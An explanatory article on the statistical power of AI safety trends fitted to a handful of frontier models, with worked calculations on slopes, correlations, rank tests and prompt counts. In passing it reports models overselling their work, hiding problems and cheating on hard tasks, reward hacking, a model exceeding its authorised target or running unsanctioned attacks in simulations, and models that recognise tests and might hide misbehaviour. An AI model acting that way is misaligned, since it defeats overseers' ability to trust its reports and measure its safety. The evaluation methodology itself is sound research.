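# Statistical power of AI safety trends fitted to a few frontier models

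## What a safety trend is and what it is made of

Developers and independent evaluators test large language models for unsafe behaviour, such as helping with harmful requests, deceiving users, cheating on tasks or taking unauthorised actions. A safety trend is a fitted relation between several models' results on such a test and their capability, size or release date. People use these trends to judge whether AI systems become safer or more dangerous as they improve. Many of the trends are based on three to six models, each tested on a few hundred prompts or fewer. With so little data, chance alone can determine whether the fitted line slopes up or down.

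Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, took an optimistic view in his late-March blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), writing that "as models become more capable, they are also more aligned, across multiple measures". Aligned roughly means that a model does what its developers and users intend. Barak added that alignment is not improving fast enough to match the higher stakes that come with capability, and that dishonesty, weakness against deliberate attacks and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without really doing it) remain unsolved. He presented all of this as intuition and drew the graphs without data, which is why he calls them fake.

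Even a perfectly measured failure rate can fall while expected harm rises, because the stakes of each failure can grow faster than failures decline. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) models expected harm as ε × r^t, where ε is the share of cases in which a model misbehaves, r is the factor by which the harm from each such case grows per unit of time, and t is time. If the failure rate halves while the harm per failure triples, expected harm rises by 50 percent.

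*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published within weeks by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was much less optimistic. Greenblatt reported that current models oversell their work, fail to mention problems and quite often cheat on very hard tasks. He drew mostly on his own use of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and found them worse than Anthropic's published safety documents had led him to expect. But he and Barak may disagree more about how well current models behave than about whether they are improving. Greenblatt found Opus 4.6 better than Opus 4.5 at finishing long tasks, and he gave about a 70 percent chance that the bad behaviour would shrink greatly, or at least stop being a main obstacle, within a year. He expected it to last longest on work that is hard to check, which is also the hardest to build tests from.

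### From a claim to a chart

To test Barak's sentence, an analyst needs two numbers for each model. The vertical axis usually shows the failure rate, which is the share of test responses that a grader (a person, a rule or another language model) judges unsafe or misaligned. The horizontal axis shows the model's capability score, size or release date. Each model is one point, and the analyst fits a line through the points. Jan Leike of Anthropic has drawn a similar chart from automated audits of successive models.

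*AM-Bench* (2026), a test suite for misaligned behaviour in AI agents, gives an example of a trend with model size on the horizontal axis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in 12.5 percent of cases, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini in 14.3 percent and the smallest version, nano, in 18.5 percent. *AM-Bench* concludes from these three models that safety increases with size within a model family. A reduced version of the test, which gave the models only an opportunity to misbehave, produced the same order but rates of 8.9, 18.1 and 20.2 percent. The gap between GPT-5.4 and mini was 1.8 points in the first version and 9.2 in the reduced one, so the steepness of the line depends heavily on which version the analyst plots.

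The direction of a trend can also depend on the choice of horizontal axis. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) placed models partway through a misaligned course of action and measured how often they declined to continue. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined about 91 percent of the time, and the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet about 76 percent. This pair is evidence against larger models being safer when plotted by size, but evidence for newer models being safer when plotted by release date, since Haiku was released later, although only by weeks.

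A safety trend can also look very different depending on which safety score is on the vertical axis. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of eight models that operate phones, reports a correlation of 0.906 between general capability and one score from its safety test, but 0.239 between capability and another score from the same test. The paper treats these figures only as descriptions of the eight models.

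### Three levels of data

Each point on such a chart is based on hundreds or thousands of runs. A run is one response, or one agent episode, on one prompt. Runs are nested within prompts, prompts within the test of one model, and models within the panel, the set on which the analyst computes the trend. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warn that ignoring this nesting tends to produce overconfident conclusions.

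More data at one level does only so much for the level above. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works this out for runs and prompts. With n prompts and K runs on each,

variance of the measured rate = (V + W/K) / n

where V is the spread in true failure probability from prompt to prompt and W is the average variation between runs of the same prompt. In Miller's worked example, with prompts spread evenly from very easy to very hard, going from one run to two cuts the variance by a third. An unlimited number of runs cuts it by two thirds and no further, because what is left comes from the choice of prompts.

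The same thing happens between prompts and models. Write each model's measured failure rate as

failure rate = a + b × capability + u + e

The term e is within-model noise, the error from the choice and wording of prompts, the randomness of sampling and the grader. If a model's true failure rate is 10 percent, one batch of 400 prompts might give 9 percent and another 12. The term u is between-model variation, the real difference in safety among equally capable models. Two models with the same capability score might have true failure rates of 5 and 15 percent because one company put more work into safety training.

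Testing each model on more prompts shrinks e but doesn't change u. Suppose equally capable models typically score 5 points above or below the trend line. With 400 prompts per model, within-model noise is about 1.5 points, and the total scatter around the line is about 5.2 points. With 10,000 prompts per model, the noise falls to 0.3 points, but the scatter only falls to 5.0. Testing five models this way produces 50,000 responses, but the trend is still fitted to five data points.

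*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results at both the response level and the model level. Its pooled comparison of two conditions used 1,200 responses in each and found a 12.8-point difference, far too large to attribute to chance. Its correlation across the six models was −0.16, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.85 to +0.70. That interval includes both strong negative and strong positive relations, so the paper rightly calls the result inconclusive.

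Adding more models would help, but the supply is limited. Few companies train frontier models, the most capable of their time, and each releases only a few a year. AISI, a government body whose main job is testing them, counted just over 30 systems in its first two years. Luettgau and colleagues also note that a single task in some benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computation. At $200 a task, running 300 tasks once costs $60,000 per model. Developers also withdraw old models, so someone who designs a better test today often cannot run it on models from two years ago. Models from the same company share data and training methods, so they are not independent draws, and twelve models from four companies carry less information than twelve unrelated ones would.

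### The statistical terms

A model that fails on 40 of 400 prompts has a measured failure rate of 10 percent. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling alone. For a simple failure rate p measured on n independent prompts, Miller gives it as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is 1.5 percentage points in this example. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 7 to 13 percent. If the study were repeated many times, 95 percent of the intervals built this way would contain the true value. Neither the standard error nor the interval includes the error from a grader that makes the same mistake every time.

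The true value also depends on which questions it covers. The US standards agency NIST, in its *New Report* of February 2026 on statistical models for evaluation, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance on the broader population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions but not on the population. A claim that models are becoming safer is nearly always about the population, so it needs the population's wider interval.

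The slope is the steepness of the fitted line. If the failure rate falls from 20 percent at a capability score of 50 to 10 percent at a score of 70, the slope is minus half a percentage point per point of capability. Correlation measures how tightly the points follow a line, on a scale from −1 to +1. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. A strong correlation does not necessarily mean a large effect, though people often read it that way. Three models with failure rates of 10.2, 10.1 and 10.0 percent, at evenly spaced, increasing capability scores, have a correlation of exactly −1 but differ very little in safety.

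Correlations also have standard errors, which depend mainly on the number of models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation across its fifteen models when the true correlation is near zero. Fifteen is a large panel in this field, yet a measured correlation of 0.3 would be only about one standard error from zero.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Suppose two models truly fail 10 and 7 percent of the time, and each answers its own 400 prompts. A standard test will find a significant difference in only about one such study in three, where "significant" means that the difference would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time if the models were equal. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with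 a stated power, usually 80 percent. The scaffolding study collected 200 responses per group from each model, so for a starting failure rate of 10 percent, the minimum detectable effect is a rise to about 20 percent.

When power is low, a null result is also almost no evidence that a trend is absent. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical help that models leave out, ranked five models by the intensity of their safety training and compared that order with one of its measures of omission. The rank correlation was 0.10, and it would have had to exceed 0.90 to be significant. A second test, of whether the correlation was close enough to zero to dismiss, was also inconclusive.

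### Three questions about one chart

People use a single chart to judge whether one model is safer than another, whether safety changed with capability across the models tested, and whether the next, more capable model will be safer. Each of these questions requires different data.

The precision of a comparison between two models depends mostly on the number of prompts and runs, so a large test helps. Comparing two models is harder than putting an upper limit on one model's rate of harm, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out, but enough testing can do it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra compares that model with the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, and Astra drew about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. In another test, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement,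 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Yet in late September 2026 AISI announced that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A claim that one model is safer than another therefore needs to specify the behaviour and the test. Even precise measurements of two models can't establish a trend, because a line can be drawn through any two points.

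A correlation between safety and capability describes the panel of models it was measured on. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* plots resistance to attacks against scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and finds an R² of 0.097. R² is the square of the correlation, so GPQA scores account for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured capability by LMArena Elo, a rating built from people's votes between chatbot answers, and found a correlation of about 0.10 with safety. It also says that making models smarter does not inherently make them safer, but a correlation across one panel can't establish that. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.07 between capability and misalignment across twelve models running simulated vending businesses. It is more careful, limiting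 its conclusion to those models and that setting.

A forecast about the next model requires everything a claim about the panel requires, plus a reason to think the old relation will continue. Even if the analyst knew the line exactly, a new model would still vary around it. With the 5-point scatter from earlier, a forecast of 8 percent means roughly 3 to 13 percent. The relation may also fail to hold for new models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that the correlation between capability and a misalignment measure was −0.45 in the first 21 models and +0.07 in 19 added later, though chance could produce a change that large in panels of about twenty.

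There are also reasons to expect a trend to break in a way that no past data could reveal. Leike told the news site Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved* that researchers are still working on "easy mode" because present models are not really superhuman. Greenblatt expects many current methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. Models already know a good deal about their own situation, and Barak writes that if they began covertly pursuing their own goals, it would be hard even to measure their alignment. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could then push the measured failure rate down while the true rate rose.

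## Calculation: what a line through three to six models can show

Suppose an analyst gives the same safety test to five models with capability scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and measures failure rates of 12, 9, 10, 6 and 5 percent. A chart of these invented results would look as convincing as many real ones, and most readers would conclude that more capable models are safer.

### The slope and its interval

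Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is capability, y is the failure rate, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Here the averages are 3 and 8.4, the upper sum is −17 and the lower sum is 10. The slope is therefore −1.7, meaning that each step up in capability goes with a failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower. The line runs from 11.8 percent at capability 1 to 5.0 percent at capability 5.

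The usual standard error of the slope depends on how far the points lie from the line. These distances, the residuals, are 0.2, −1.1, 1.6, −0.7 and 0.0 points. The formulas are

s = √(Σ residual² / (n − 2))

standard error of b = s / √Σ(x − x̄)²

where n is the number of models and s is the typical scatter around the line. The squared residuals add up to 4.3, so s is 1.20 points and the standard error is 0.38.

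The division is by n − 2 because fitting a line uses up two pieces of information, its height and its slope. Two models always lie exactly on some line, so they provide no information about scatter. Three models provide one piece, or one degree of freedom, and five models provide three. An estimate of scatter from so little information is very unreliable, and a confidence interval has to allow for that. It does so by replacing the familiar multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For five models the multiplier is 3.18, and the 95 percent interval for the slope runs from −2.9 to −0.5. That excludes zero, so the trend is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.021. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no trend.)

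The correlation r and the number of models n determine whether a slope is significant, because the slope divided by its standard error equals r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²). For each number of models, there is therefore a minimum correlation below which the slope cannot be significant.

| Models | t multiplier | Correlation needed for significance at 5 percent | p-value of a perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
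| 3 | 12.7 | 0.997 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 4.30 | 0.950 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 3.18 | 0.878 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 2.78 | 0.811 | 0.003 |

The multipliers agree with a table from NIST (2015), and the correlations agree with the University of Sussex's *Table of critical values for Pearson's r*. All the figures are two-sided, so they allow for a trend in either direction. The last column is for a different test, which uses only the order of the models.

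With three models, even a correlation of 0.99 has a p-value of 0.09. The three GPT-5.4 models in *AM-Bench* have failure rates of 18.5, 14.3 and 12.5 percent, from smallest to largest. Treating them as equally spaced in size gives a correlation of −0.97 and a slope of −3.0 percentage points per step, with a 95% confidence interval from −11.8 to +5.8. The largest model may well be safer than the smallest, but three models can't establish a general relation between size and safety.

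The five-model trend is significant, with a correlation of −0.93 against a threshold of 0.878 in magnitude. It remains significant if the second or third model is removed, but not if the first, fourth or fifth is. Without the first model, the slope barely changes, from −1.7 to −1.6, but its interval widens to between −4.4 and +1.2. Real panels lose models for ordinary reasons, such as a developer withdrawing an old one or a test harness failing to run.

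### Counting the orderings

The t interval assumes that the scatter around the line follows a bell curve of constant width, and five points are too few to check this. A rank test avoids the assumption by calculating how often chance alone would put the models in an order at least this close to a consistent rise or fall.

If capability and safety were unrelated, every ordering of the failure rates would be equally likely. Four models have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orderings. One is perfectly decreasing and one is perfectly increasing, so a perfect ordering has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. No result from four models can therefore be significant at the 0.05 level on a two-sided rank test. Five models have 120 orderings, so a perfect ordering has a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017.

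The second and third models in the invented panel are out of order. OnlineStatBook's *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)* works through an example with the same pattern, one swap of neighbours among five. Of the 120 possible orderings, five are at least this close to perfect order and another five are at least this close to perfect reverse order, so the two-sided p-value is 10/120, or about 0.083. The five failure rates are therefore significant on the t test but not on the rank test.

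A one-sided test would halve the rank p-value to 0.042 and make the trend significant again. This is legitimate only if the analyst committed to a direction before seeing the data and would have ignored a trend the other way. People make claims in both directions about AI safety, so a one-sided test is hard to justify here. With six models, a trend with one pair of neighbours swapped is still significant on the two-sided test, at 0.017.

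### Points that fit too well

So far the calculation has used only the five percentages. If each comes from 100 separate prompts, the standard error is 3.2 points for the 12 percent figure and 2.2 points for the 5 percent figure. With that much sampling error, the measured failure rates would typically scatter about 2.8 points around a straight line even if the five true rates lay exactly on it, but they scatter by only 1.2 points.

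The same comparison works for the slope. Prompt sampling alone gives it a standard error of

√(Σ(x − x̄)² × p(1 − p)/100) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where p is each model's failure rate. The result is about 0.87 points, more than twice the 0.38 that came from the residuals. The points fit the line better than they should.

The residuals are most likely this small because the errors in the five measured rates happened to fall close to a straight line. If the true rates lay on a line, sampling would produce residuals this small about one time in ten, so the coincidence isn't very remarkable. Three degrees of freedom give only a rough estimate of the scatter, and an estimate of 1.2 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.5.

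The points might also line up because an analyst tried several safety measures and capability scores and showed the chart with the neatest line. Reusing the same prompts could have a similar effect. If all five models answer the same 100 prompts and the batch happens to be hard, all the failure rates rise together, which moves the line up without changing its slope. In that case 0.87 would overstate the error in the slope.

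If each model answered its own prompts, though, 0.87 is roughly a minimum, because real differences between equally capable models can only add to it. The interval then runs from −3.4 to almost zero, so the trend is borderline significant even before the analyst allows for those differences.

Over many repetitions of the study, the t interval would still contain the true slope about 95 percent of the time, with some intervals much too wide and others much too narrow. But anyone who knows the number of prompts can tell that this one is probably too narrow. It makes sense to compute both standard errors and to be suspicious whenever the one from the residuals is much smaller.

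### Forecasting a sixth model

For a sixth model with a capability score of 6, the line gives a failure rate of 3.3 percent. The standard error of that forecast is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

where x₀ is the capability of the new model. The 1 under the root stands for the new model's own scatter around the line. The next term is the uncertainty in the line's height, and the last is the uncertainty in its slope, which matters more the further the forecast lies from the middle of the data. Here the terms are 1, 0.2 and 0.9. The standard error is 1.73 points, and multiplying by 3.18 gives a 95 percent prediction interval from −2.2 to 8.8 percent.

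A failure rate can't be negative, so the interval for the sixth model runs from zero to 8.8 percent. The fifth model failed 5 percent of the time. The sixth could fail considerably more often, or almost never, and still be consistent with the fitted trend. A statistically significant decline across five models therefore doesn't show that the next model will be safer than the last.

More models would shrink the second and third terms but not the first. The calculation also assumes a scatter of 1.2 points, which is optimistic.

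An accurate forecast can also be weak evidence for a trend. A line fitted to the first four models alone predicts a failure rate of exactly 5.0 percent for the fifth, which is what the fifth model scored. But the prediction interval from four models runs from −5 to 15 percent, so a fifth model with a higher failure rate than any of the first four would also have been consistent with the forecast.

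The impossible negative values come from fitting a straight line to percentages. At a capability of 8, the line itself drops below zero. Analysts can avoid this by fitting the logarithm of the odds of failure instead, which keeps every forecast between 0 and 100 percent. This corrects the lower end of the interval but adds no information about where in the interval the next model's failure rate will fall.

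### Correlations and the chance of finding one

Many papers report a correlation without an interval. Fisher's transformation supplies an approximate one. It converts r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). The analyst adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts the two ends back. For a correlation of 0.8 among five models, z is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.71, so the interval runs from −0.28 to 0.99. A correlation that most people would call strong is therefore compatible with a nearly perfect relation, with none, and with a weak one in the opposite direction. For three models the formula divides by zero and there is no interval to report.

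The same transformation gives the power of a planned study. If the true correlation is 0.5, a panel of five models will find it significant only about 12 or 13 percent of the time. The number of models needed for 80 percent power is approximately

n = 3 + (2.80 / z)²

where z is the transformed true correlation, and 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for significance, and 0.84, for the 80 percent. That works out at about 85 models for a true correlation of 0.3, 29 for 0.5, 14 for 0.7 and 10 for 0.8. Even the 30 or so systems that AISI tested in its first two years would give adequate power only for correlations of about 0.5 or more.

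*Safety, or Just Capability?* is unusual in publishing this kind of calculation. With 18 models, it reports about 35 percent power to detect a correlation of 0.4 and a minimum detectable correlation of 0.62. It also calls the result of one benchmark, run on only five models, inconclusive. That caution was justified, since a correlation found among seven models disappeared in the larger panel.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) recommend simulation for designs that no formula fits, in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. An analyst planning a safety trend would choose the number of models, their capability scores, a true slope, the between-model variation and the number of prompts. A computer then generates thousands of artificial studies from those assumptions and runs the planned test on each. Power is the share of these studies that give a significant result in the right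 direction. The analyst has to guess the true slope and the variation, so Card and colleagues advise repeating the simulation over a range of guesses. They also warn against computing power afterwards from the effect the study found, because the result only restates the p-value.

### Why significant results from small panels mislead

When a study has low power, a statistically significant estimate tends to overstate the true effect and can even have the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed a measure of each error among significant results. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M error (for magnitude), is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the size of the true effect. The Type S error rate (for sign) is the probability that a significant estimate points in the wrong direction. At 80 percent power, significant estimates are on average 12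 percent too large and almost never have the wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50 percent, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10 percent.

The minimum correlations in the table explain why. With five models, a correlation must have a strength of at least 0.878 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.5, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by at least 75 percent. Those results would average about 0.93, which is also the strength of the correlation in the invented panel.

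The same is true of the slope. Suppose the true slope is −0.5 points per step and the only scatter comes from testing each model on 100 separate prompts. A five-model study would find a significant slope about 7 percent of the time. Those significant slopes would average about 1.7 points per step in size, more than three times the true value, and about 12 percent of them would be positive. So a reader who sees a significant slope of −1.7 can't tell whether the true slope is −1.7 or much flatter. Even if it were −1.7, an exact repeat of the study with new prompts would find a significant slope only about 28 percent of the time.

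Bertoldo, Zandonella Callegher and Altoè (2022), in *Designing Studies and Evaluating Research Results*, describe a brain-imaging study of 13 people that reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social exclusion and activity in one brain region. Other researchers thought a realistic value for correlations of this sort was about 0.25. If the true correlation was about 0.25, the study had 13 percent power, a correlation had to exceed 0.55 to be significant, and significant correlations would be about 2.6 times too large on average.

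Even a large sample can produce misleading results if the true effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin examined a study of 2,972 people that found the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a first-born daughter. Research on other influences on the sex ratio suggested that any real difference was well under 1 point. Even if the difference were a full point, a statistically significant result from a study of that size would have the wrong sign 19 percent of the time and overstate the difference about eightfold.

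All these calculations need a plausible true effect. Gelman and Carlin insist that it come from outside the study, since a significant estimate from the study itself is probably inflated. For safety trends, the larger panels are an obvious source. AISI's R² for attack resistance implies a correlation of about 0.31, and *PropensityBench* found one of about 0.10. If 0.3 is typical, a five-model study has about 7 percent power, and a significant finding from one deserves little weight. Correlations may differ between kinds of unsafe behaviour, so an analyst who expects a much stronger one could be right, but would need an argument that doesn't depend on the five points.

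Selecting which trends to report makes the problem worse. If an analyst computes trends for ten independent safety measures that have no real relation to capability, the chance that at least one is significant is about 40 percent. Blog posts and model announcements also have room for only a few charts, and flat or messy ones are less likely to be included.

Statisticians disagree about how useful Type S and Type M errors are. In *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, Gelman (2016) admitted to not usually using them, preferring not to summarise data by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising because Gelman and Carlin's original article had recommended the calculations quite forcefully. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, Lakens and colleagues (2026) accept that they are useful for teaching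 and for discussing studies that didn't follow good practice, but argue that other tools are better for designing studies and interpreting results. One is the critical effect size, which is the smallest effect that could have been statistically significant. Another is a test of whether the effect exceeds the smallest effect that would matter, rather than whether it differs from zero.

This dispute changes very little for small panels of AI models. The critical effect size for a correlation among five models is 0.878, and a reader who compares that with a reported 0.93 gets much the same warning as from an exaggeration ratio. The minimum-effect test is, if anything, stricter. If a decline matters only when it is steeper than half a point per step, the slope of −1.7, with its standard error of 0.87 from prompt sampling, fails a one-sided test against that minimum.

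### Errors in the capability score

The calculations above treat each model's capability as known. In fact it is another measurement, usually from a benchmark with a few hundred questions, and errors in it tend to weaken a correlation. The effect depends on reliability, the share of the variation in scores across a panel that reflects real differences between the models. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated,

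expected correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of capability × reliability of safety)

*Safety, or Just Capability?* estimates a reliability of 0.96 for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.70 for its misalignment measure. At those reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.41, and detecting it with 80 percent power would take about 45 models instead of 29. The 0.70 is rough because it comes from comparing only two scenarios, one about blackmail and one about leaking information. The two scenarios may disagree partly because they measure different things.

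Reliability also depends on how similar the models are. In the same study, MMLU scores had a typical standard error of 1.6 points and a standard deviation of 8.7 points across the panel, so measurement error was negligible by comparison. If the true scores of a few frontier models had a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same 1.6-point error would reduce reliability to about 0.61. A panel limited to the best models of the day can therefore fail to reveal a real relation with capability.

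Measurement error affects the slope differently from the correlation. Errors in the failure rates add scatter but don't change the slope on average. Errors in capability flatten the line, on average multiplying its slope by the reliability. With a reliability of 0.61, a true slope of −1.7 would come out at about −1.0 on average.

In a panel of five models, random errors in the capability scores can easily strengthen a correlation by accident, and the cases in which they do are the ones most likely to reach significance. A trend found with noisy scores in such a small panel therefore can't be assumed to be stronger than it looks, though that assumption would often be reasonable in a large panel.

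### When five models are enough

Five models are enough if the effect is large and steady, since larger and less variable effects need smaller samples, as Card and colleagues note. The problems Gelman and Carlin describe almost disappear at 80 percent power. But five models give that much power to detect a correlation only if the true correlation is at least about 0.94.

The power to detect a falling failure rate depends on the size of the total fall, from the least to the most capable model, relative to the scatter around the line. For 80 percent power with equally spaced models, the fall must be about 23 times the scatter with three models, 7.6 times with four, 5.4 times with five and 4.5 times with six. Suppose that models typically differ from the line by 5 points, and that sampling error from testing each on 800 prompts brings the total scatter to about 5.2 points. A three-model study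 would then need a fall of about 120 points, which is impossible. A five-model study would need about 28 points, such as a fall from 35 percent to 7, and a six-model study would need about 23.

Falls of 28 points do happen in AI safety. For example, five models might have failure rates of 40, 27, 24, 9 and 4 percent, again with 100 prompts per model. The slope is −9.0, with an interval from −12.1 to −5.9. Prompt sampling gives a standard error of 1.2, close to the 1.0 from the residuals, so the points aren't suspiciously close to the line. The trend stays significant whichever single model the analyst removes. Having only five points is therefore not enough reason to reject this trend.

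Even so, the straight line predicts a failure rate of −6 percent for the next model, which is impossible. The decline has to slow down, but the data can't show when it will slow or at what level it will stop. Five points also can't separate the effect of capability from that of anything else that increases in the same order, such as release date or the developer's spending on safety training.

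## Calculation: how many prompts each model needs

With 100 prompts per model, sampling error alone was more than enough to explain the scatter in the invented five-model panel. The number of prompts needed to reduce that error depends mainly on how rare the failures are.

### Why rare failures are expensive to compare

With 400 prompts, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is 2.5 percentage points for a model that fails half the time and 0.5 points for one that fails 1 percent of the time. The 0.5-point error is half of the second model's failure rate. That model would fail about four times in the test, and could easily fail two or seven times on another batch of prompts. When failures are rare, the relative error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures, so a test with thousands of prompts and four failures is still imprecise.

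To detect a difference between two models with 80 percent power on a two-sided test, each model must answer about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts of its own, where p₁ and p₂ are the true failure rates and 7.85 is the square of the 2.80 used earlier for correlations. For a newer model that fails half as often as an older one, the formula gives these numbers:

| Failure rate falls from | to | Prompts per model |
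|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 |

In every row, the two models together produce roughly 60 to 70 failures, which is about the number needed to detect a halving of the failure rate. When failures are rarer, collecting that many takes more prompts.

Fitting a line through more models barely lowers the number of prompts each one needs. If the true rates of five equally spaced models fell in a straight line from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, each model would still need about 3,700 prompts.

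*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies this kind of calculation to eight published test suites. It assumes a 1 percent failure rate, which it takes as representative of frontier models, and simulates how often each suite would detect a drop to 0.5 percent.

| Suite | Content | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | safe requests, to catch needless refusals | 250 | 14.9% |
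| HarmBench | harmful requests | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | harmful requests | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | multiple-choice questions | 2,100 | 59.3% |

None of the eight suites reaches 80 percent power, which would require about 3,679 prompts per model on a one-sided test or 4,670 on a two-sided test. The power figures in the table are consistent with a one-sided test. On a two-sided test, AdvBench would have about 15 percent power and SafetyBench about 47 percent.

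The simulation uses only the number of prompts in each suite and an assumed failure rate. XSTest and SafetyBench don't measure harmful output, so their rows are best read as the power of any test with 250 or 2,100 prompts. If the assumed rate is 8 percent instead of 1 percent, half of the suites have adequate power. A suite that easily distinguished older, less safe models can therefore become too small as failure rates fall.

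### Putting a ceiling on one model's rate

The same paper shows that setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate takes far fewer prompts. A model that fails each prompt with probability p has a probability of (1 − p)^n of passing all n independent prompts. That probability drops below 5 percent after 299 prompts if the failure rate is 1 percent, and after 2,995 prompts if the rate is 0.1 percent.

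Run backwards, the formula turns a clean result into an upper limit. If a model has no failures in n prompts, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is the "rule of three", which the paper traces to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). No failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57 percent on the failure rate, and no failures on 2,100 prompts gives a bound of 0.14 percent.

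Running 299 prompts without a failure is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, but showing that one model fails half as often as another at that level takes thousands of prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent would get through all 299 without a failure only 22 percent of the time. To do so four times out of five, a model needs a true rate below about 0.07 percent.

A result with no failures can also be good evidence for one failure rate over another. No failures in 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if a model's failure rate is 0.5 percent as if it is 1 percent. For rates of 0.05 and 0.1 percent, it is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, which is hardly any evidence.

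Upper bounds are of little use for fitting a trend. If one model fails on 0.1 percent of prompts and another on 0.01 percent, there is a 56 percent chance that both show no failures on 520 prompts each. The chart would then show the two models as equally safe, although one fails ten times as often as the other.

The bound also covers only prompts like the ones in the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared AdvBench and HarmBench with about 9,000 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Real attackers' prompts might be closer to the benchmarks than ordinary queries are, but the paper's data included no large collection of attackers' prompts to test this.

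### Related prompts

These calculations assume that each prompt provides independent information. But many safety suites include several versions of the same harmful request, reworded, translated or put into different templates. A model that refuses one version will often refuse the others, so ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated requests.

Miller, whose 2024 article is the starting point for much current practice, recommends clustered standard errors for such tests. The analyst groups related prompts into clusters and computes

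clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(Σ over clusters of (sum of deviations in the cluster)²)

where a deviation is the score on one prompt minus the average score. If results within a cluster are unrelated, the deviations tend to cancel and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error. If they move together, the sums are large and so is the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On a third test, RACE-H, it rose by only 10 percent.

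The design effect can be used before a test is run to estimate roughly how much information is lost by clustering prompts. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 1,000 prompts, 25 from each of 40 templates, and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the test is about as informative as one with 294 independent prompts.

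Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, or 1.2 percent (95 percent interval, 0.3 to 3.1). But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and readers can't tell from the number of prompts how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response is more relevant because users receive single responses.

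Miller advises averaging the repeated answers to each prompt and then computing the standard error from those averages, not from all 1,640 responses. Repeats can still help a lot when a model's answers to the same prompt vary. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5.

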